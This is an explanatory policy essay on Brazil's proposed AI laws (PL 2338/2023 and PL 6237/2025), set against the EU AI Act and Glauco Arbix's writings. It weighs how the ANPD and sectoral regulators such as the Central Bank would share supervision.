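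Most of the European high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Cooley, the resulting regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The delay was meant to give companies technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply.

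The EU added rules at the same time. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, lists two new bans that start on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the changes also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. The earlier bans and the duties for general-purpose models remain in force.

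Brazilian deputies therefore can't yet see how the European high-risk rules affect companies. They can still learn from the reason for the delay, since the Senate bill also leaves many details to later regulation. If the deadline arrived before those details were settled, Brazilian companies would have to comply without knowing the detailed rules, which is what the EU wanted to avoid.

### A European copy or a lighter model

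Critics who say the Senate bill copies European legislation have good evidence. Campos Thomaz noted the European inspiration of the 2023 draft, and the Senate bill's wording also suggests European influence. Brazilian law normally calls a human being a *pessoa natural*, whereas Portuguese law and the Portuguese versions of EU legislation use *pessoa singular*. The bill uses both terms, and *pessoa singular* appears in the passages on crime prediction and biometric confirmation, which closely resemble the European text.

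*100 IA*, a publication of the Institute for Technology and Society (ITS Rio), notes that the bill reduces Europe's four levels of risk to three. The number of levels is a poor guide to how much work a company has to do. The optional self-assessment, the omission of credit scoring and the lower fines are better evidence that the Brazilian model is lighter. Some people who want stronger rules agree that it is lighter, and regret this. One researcher complained to Brasil de Fato that much had left the high-risk category and that many rules had become good practices.

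Brazil borrowed the European framework and relaxed many of the duties on companies, but the Senate bill gives individuals stronger rights than Europe does and requires impact assessments more broadly. A deputy who wanted to move further from Europe would have to say which of these parts to cut.

### Arbix's 2020 article on transparency

Arbix (2020) dealt with these questions in *A transparência no centro da construção de uma IA ética*, before the Senate bill or the EU AI Act existed. He submitted the article to the journal *Novos Estudos Cebrap* in March 2020, a month after Bismarck filed PL 21/2020. The article is about the ethics of algorithms that learn from data and discusses neither bill.

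Arbix's main concern is deep learning, which uses networks of artificial neurons. Training strengthens or weakens the connections between them until the results improve. The programmer doesn't write the final rules for a decision and often can't reconstruct them, so specialists call such a system a "black box". Arbix contrasts it with decision trees, whose steps are much easier to follow.

This opacity conflicts with people's rights because someone who doesn't know the criteria for a decision can hardly show that those criteria were wrong or discriminatory. In Arbix's example of credit, developers first have to decide what makes a borrower trustworthy, which is a vague concept, and may combine it with the lender's profit margin and acceptable risk. Age, income, gender and education can also influence the result, and the data can carry existing prejudice into it. Even a representative sample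 doesn't guarantee that a model will work equally well for every group.

Arbix acknowledges that deep learning's complexity makes it both accurate and opaque, and that in some fields it may make fewer mistakes than people do. He doesn't propose abandoning it, but he considers human supervision practically mandatory in sensitive areas such as health. He also rejects the idea that a system's autonomy excuses its designers, arguing that they bear more responsibility the more autonomous it is.

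Arbix wants algorithms to be explainable, so that people can trace how an algorithm reaches a result, and auditable, so that users or public officials can test and correct them. He thinks codes of ethics are insufficient because most have no means of enforcement, so he calls for standards and more precise laws. He also wants companies and universities to have expert committees that can stop projects, and AI professionals to be trained in ethics. To make the debate less abstract, he recommends examining how each technique benefits or harms human rights.

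Arbix looks to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2018 privacy law, for European rules. He credits it with establishing a right to ask about the logic behind an algorithm's decision, and notes that it served as a reference for Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, which reflects this right in Article 20. He wrote that legislation protected users poorly almost everywhere and that the GDPR aimed to change this, but he thought questions about explainability remained open. His approval of the GDPR does not show what he thinks of the later AI Act.

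The Senate bill meets several of his demands. It includes enforceable penalties, and its impact assessment is very close to the human rights test he recommended. People affected by high-risk systems would gain the explanation and human review he considered important. The bill does less for his example, since a bank's credit-scoring system would not be high-risk unless regulators added it. A rejected borrower would still depend mainly on the LGPD for an explanation.

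The bill also does not resolve the black-box dilemma. If nobody can explain how a neural network reached its decision, a company could argue that the state of the art allows only a partial explanation. A stricter law could require companies to use a more transparent method for certain decisions, even if it is somewhat less accurate. Arbix does not propose such a rule in the article, but hopes that research will make AI more transparent or move beyond its current forms.

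The 2020 article's aim of protecting society without inhibiting scientific creativity is an early version of his later formula. The bill's exemption for research before a product reaches the market fits that aim, but it fits less well with his 2024 essay, in which he wanted governments to set limits on research and development as well as on use.

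## Who should supervise AI in Brazil

Arbix wants public authorities to set the limits on AI and doesn't trust companies to do it alone. The Senate bill would share the task between the data protection authority, the ANPD, and industry regulators, in a network called the SIA. Banks, researchers and rights groups disagree about how much power each should have. Arbix is not known to have commented on the ANPD, the SIA or a new AI agency.

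### Arbix on self-regulation

In his introduction to the Revista USP issue, Arbix calls the self-regulation of large language models a "simulacro", or sham. A few companies dominate these models, and he thinks letting them regulate themselves only prolongs the policy that has guided digitalisation since the 1970s. He blames that policy for today's lack of control and for mass disinformation, which undermines the search for facts on which democracy depends.

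Arbix is also concerned about the power of the large corporations that have led the development of generative models since 2016, which he considers stronger than most countries. He writes that they constrain governments and hinder attempts to build national and global regulation. He therefore insists that governments have a duty to set limits, and that Brazil needs its own rules and institutions if it is to help shape global ones.

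Arbix gives no example of a company stopping a particular rule, and the history of the Senate bill is mixed evidence. The CNI got workers' participation in impact assessments removed, but the Senate passed the bill despite resistance from Google and Meta.

Despite his criticism, Arbix supports some internal controls. In 2020 he wanted companies to have expert committees with the power to stop projects. The Senate bill would also let companies write codes of good practice and form non-profit associations to regulate themselves, but public regulators would still inspect and punish them.

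### How the SIA would work

The bill authorises the federal executive to set up the SIA, a network that the ANPD would coordinate. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) reprints the relevant articles beside its own proposed amendments. The ANPD would issue binding general rules on what companies must publish about their use of AI, how they carry out algorithmic impact assessments, and how they report serious incidents.

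Sectoral regulators would write the specific rules for their own industries, with the Central Bank covering banking, Anatel telecommunications and Anvisa health products. Each would specify which uses in its field are high-risk, receive the impact assessments, inspect companies and punish violations. The ANPD would publish a single list of all the high-risk uses they identify. A council for cooperation between regulators and a committee of scientists and other experts would complete the network.

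Some activities have no regulator. For example, no retail agency oversees a clothing shop that uses AI to spot suspected shoplifters. Article 47 makes the ANPD the "residual regulator" of such activities, with full powers to write rules, inspect and punish.

The ANPD would coordinate the other regulators without being their superior. According to Steibel (2025) in *O dilema dos Guarda-chuvas*, a presentation for ITS Rio, the preliminary draft made one authority the central body for applying the law, but the text now before the Chamber rules out any hierarchy within the SIA and lets sectoral regulators prevail on technical questions in their own markets.

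People who followed the bill closely describe the balance between the ANPD and sectoral agencies differently. Brasil de Fato reported that the SIA would have a residual role and that sectoral agencies would keep the main one. Senator Pacheco emphasises the ANPD's coordinating role in his preface to Bioni, Alves and colleagues (2026), *Inteligência Artificial*. Both descriptions fit the bill, which lets the ANPD set general rules that bind everyone but does not let it overrule a sectoral regulator on a technical matter.

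### A complaint about a bank's credit model

Suppose an employee notices that a bank's credit model rejects Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same income and payment history. She can report this anonymously to the ANPD, which must protect her identity.

The Central Bank supervises the bank, so it would normally take over the case. The bill doesn't set out how the ANPD should hand over a complaint, but it lets SIA members sign agreements on such procedures. Without an agreement, the two bodies could each wait for the other to act, or both investigate.

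The ANPD and a sectoral regulator can investigate a system jointly only if it is high-risk, and credit scoring is no longer on the list of high-risk systems. The ANPD may also order an audit of a system that has "relevant legal effects", but a bank could dispute whether refusing a loan has such effects. The Central Bank could add credit scoring to the list, but it would have to give banks a transition period, so the new duties would come too late for people already refused loans because of their scores.

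The Central Bank could still act, because the bill's ban on unlawful discrimination covers AI systems at every risk level. If the Central Bank confirmed the complaint, it could negotiate a commitment from the bank to correct the model, or fine it.

A negotiated solution may be more likely. Palma (2025), in *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, argues that Brazilian authorities detect few violations and collect very little of the fines they impose. Federal agencies have therefore turned to agreements that convert fines into investments in the public interest. A corrected model might help the rejected applicants more than a fine would, if the Central Bank checked the correction.

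The ANPD would keep its existing powers under the LGPD, so it could also open separate proceedings over how the bank used personal data. Banks particularly want to avoid being punished twice in this way.

### Why the government sent a second bill

On 8 December 2025 the government introduced PL 6237/2025, a companion bill that deals almost entirely with the SIA, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*. The government wanted to avoid a "vício de iniciativa", a defect in who proposed the law (CGI.br, 2026). Under Brazil's Constitution, only the president may propose bills that create or organise bodies of the federal executive. Because PL 2338/2023 came from a senator, a company facing a fine could ask a court to strike down the articles that gave the regulator its powers.

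The ministers who signed the proposal gave a more practical reason. They wrote to the president that the executive should itself propose how to organise its agencies for the work that PL 2338/2023 would give them. They also stressed that existing sectoral regulators, not new ones, would oversee AI in their own fields. Marques Junior (2025) reproduces their explanation together with the bill in *Indicação nº 121/2025*.

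Besides repairing a legal defect, the companion bill puts a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA) at the top of the SIA. Its members would be the head of the ANPD and the heads of up to five ministries. The council would approve strategic guidelines for regulation, which the ANPD and the sectoral regulators would have to implement. It could also ask them to review the high-risk list. Other members of the SIA would give non-binding technical opinions before the council approved a guideline.

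Ministers answer to an elected president and can coordinate regulation with industrial policy, research and training. But they also run departments that buy and use AI, and they would hold as many as five seats on the council, while the ANPD would hold one. The ANPD could ask public bodies about their high-risk systems and issue recommendations, but a council dominated by ministers would set the guidelines for its work.

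The ANPD would also lose powers to the sectoral regulators. In the Senate bill, it receives anonymous complaints, orders audits and can reclassify a system together with the relevant regulator. The companion bill gives these powers to the sectoral regulators, and to the ANPD only where no such regulator exists. The bank employee would therefore take her complaint to the Central Bank, which could order an audit or an impact assessment itself. Joint investigations would no longer depend on whether the system was high-risk.

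The ANPD's reach would grow in one respect, because its residual power would cover "economic and social" activities, whereas the Senate bill mentions only economic ones. A charity that used AI to decide who receives food parcels would more clearly fall under the ANPD's supervision.

In May 2026, Jornal Empresas & Negócios described both bills as awaiting the Chamber, and no vote on the companion bill, PL 6237/2025, has been reported since. The bills depend on each other because PL 6237/2025 contains few of the duties its regulators are supposed to enforce, and without it the supervisors' powers under PL 2338/2023 would be open to challenge in court.

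### The ANPD as a regulatory agency

The ANPD has become a regulatory agency since the Senate voted. According to the Câmara dos Deputados, the president converted it on 17 September 2025 through a provisional measure, which takes effect immediately. Congress made the change permanent with *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026*, which also created a career for specialists in data protection regulation. The A in ANPD now stands for *Agência* instead of *Autoridade*.

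The agency is linked to the Ministry of Justice but has its own assets and makes its own technical, administrative and financial decisions, under the Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026*. The decree defines the agency's purpose as protecting personal data and the rights of children and adolescents online. The agency can already act when an AI system misuses personal data, but it won't have the general role described in the Senate bill unless Congress passes a law.

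The ANPD's new status removes one objection to giving it that role, since a legally autonomous agency is better placed to coordinate the Central Bank than an office controlled by a ministry. It doesn't mean the agency has enough staff. Baumert (2026), in *Elevation of Brazil ANPD to federal regulator brings tougher enforcement tests*, reported that the change brought more independence, more federal oversight and immediate new responsibilities for children's data. Supervising AI would add to that work.

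Before it became an agency, the ANPD (2024) commented on the Senate's draft and supported a hybrid system in which bodies such as Anatel and the Central Bank would keep their powers under a central coordinator. It asked for the coordinating role, arguing that its mandate to protect data made it the most suitable body. The ANPD had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its mandate does overlap with AI supervision because many AI systems that judge people rely on personal data.

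### What banks, ITS Rio and Data Privacy Brasil want

Febraban wants each sectoral regulator to have full and exclusive power over AI in its industry. Its presentation to deputies, *Inteligência Artificial* (2025), argues that a regulator that knows an industry can better judge a system's risks and benefits. Since the Central Bank can already punish banks, Febraban sees no reason to treat the same conduct differently because a bank used a particular technology. The ANPD would collect good practices from the regulated industries and supervise only the unregulated ones.

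Febraban is right that two regulators shouldn't fine a bank twice for the same act. Its claim that existing rules already guide banks' use of AI is weaker. It cites one resolution on managing risk and capital and another on cybersecurity and cloud services. These help keep a bank solvent and its systems secure, which is different from checking whether a credit model treats applicants fairly. The Central Bank could write rules on fairness, but its expertise in banking doesn't guarantee that it would prioritize them.

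Steibel also wants sectoral rules to prevail, but pays more attention to companies outside the regulated industries. He objects that the bill divides decisions about high-risk and general-purpose systems among several bodies. He would add a sentence to Article 1 giving sectoral regulators precedence in their fields, and would exempt low-risk AI and new systems from universities or start-ups.

Arbix's most important change is to Article 47, where he would limit the ANPD's residual power with the words "no âmbito de suas atribuições" (within its remit). That power is very broad. It covers retail, which has no agency of its own and is the largest sector in the company ranking he presented, with about R$374 billion. A data protection agency with full authority over every shop's software could easily burden companies whose AI poses little danger.

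But the proposed words would change almost nothing if the ANPD's remit included everything in the new AI law. If the remit covered only data protection and children's rights, nobody would supervise an AI system that harmed adults in an unregulated industry without using personal data. An exemption for low-risk systems would address the burden on small companies more directly and leave no such gap.

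Data Privacy Brasil wants a stronger coordinator. It argues that the Senate bill creates conflicts of authority and that regulators could issue contradictory rules, which would confuse companies and people affected by AI. Under its amendments, sectoral regulators could issue specific rules only based on ANPD guidelines. The ANPD would take priority in opening investigations, could revise a sectoral regulator's risk classification and would have the final administrative word on what the law means. In the credit case, the ANPD could open the investigation and invite the Central Bank to join.

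This would protect people more evenly, because a job applicant and a borrower would have the same minimum safeguards. It could also cause delays, because the Central Bank would have to wait for the ANPD to issue its guidelines, even if the bank had already identified a problem.

Palma, a law professor whose legal opinion Data Privacy Brasil commissioned, is more cautious than the organisation. She agrees that the ANPD's general rules should bind the whole network, but thinks its guidelines should only be recommendations. She rejects a "super agência" because no single body could understand uses as different as monitoring dams, analysing medical tests and controlling motorway traffic, and because companies could capture one powerful agency more easily. Instead of a hierarchy, she proposes a shared calendar for new rules, joint decisions and a procedure for settling disputes between regulators.

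Palma's solution suits the credit case best. The Central Bank would examine the model, the ANPD's general rules would set the minimum standard, and a joint decision could prevent two fines for the same act. But the solution depends on agencies cooperating, so the procedure for settling disputes would need deadlines and someone to make the final decision.

### How far Arbix's principles decide the matter

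None of these proposals would leave supervision to companies, which Arbix's principles rule out. Even the banks want a public regulator with full powers. Data Privacy Brasil, summarising the Chamber's 2025 hearings, saw a Brazilian approach emerging that differed from both American self-regulation and a more centralised European model.

Supporters of a strong ANPD could cite Arbix's warning that AI companies are more powerful than most countries, since a large company might exploit disagreements between a dozen agencies. Supporters of sectoral regulators could cite his reported remark that heavily regulated industries produce important innovations. Arbix himself drew neither conclusion. His call for national institutions leaves the question open, because it comes in a part of the essay about training, research and public data, and he doesn't say what the institutions should be.

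His wish for Brazil to help shape global institutions doesn't favour one bill over the other either, because both give the ANPD a role in representing the country abroad, with the executive coordinating. He also doesn't discuss how independent a regulator should be from ministers, the main question the CBIA raises.

Arbix's 2020 demand for auditable algorithms is more useful here. The Central Bank and the ANPD could both carry out audits, with or without a council of ministers above them. The narrow reading of Steibel's amendment would not meet this demand, because some systems in unregulated industries would have no public supervisor to audit them.
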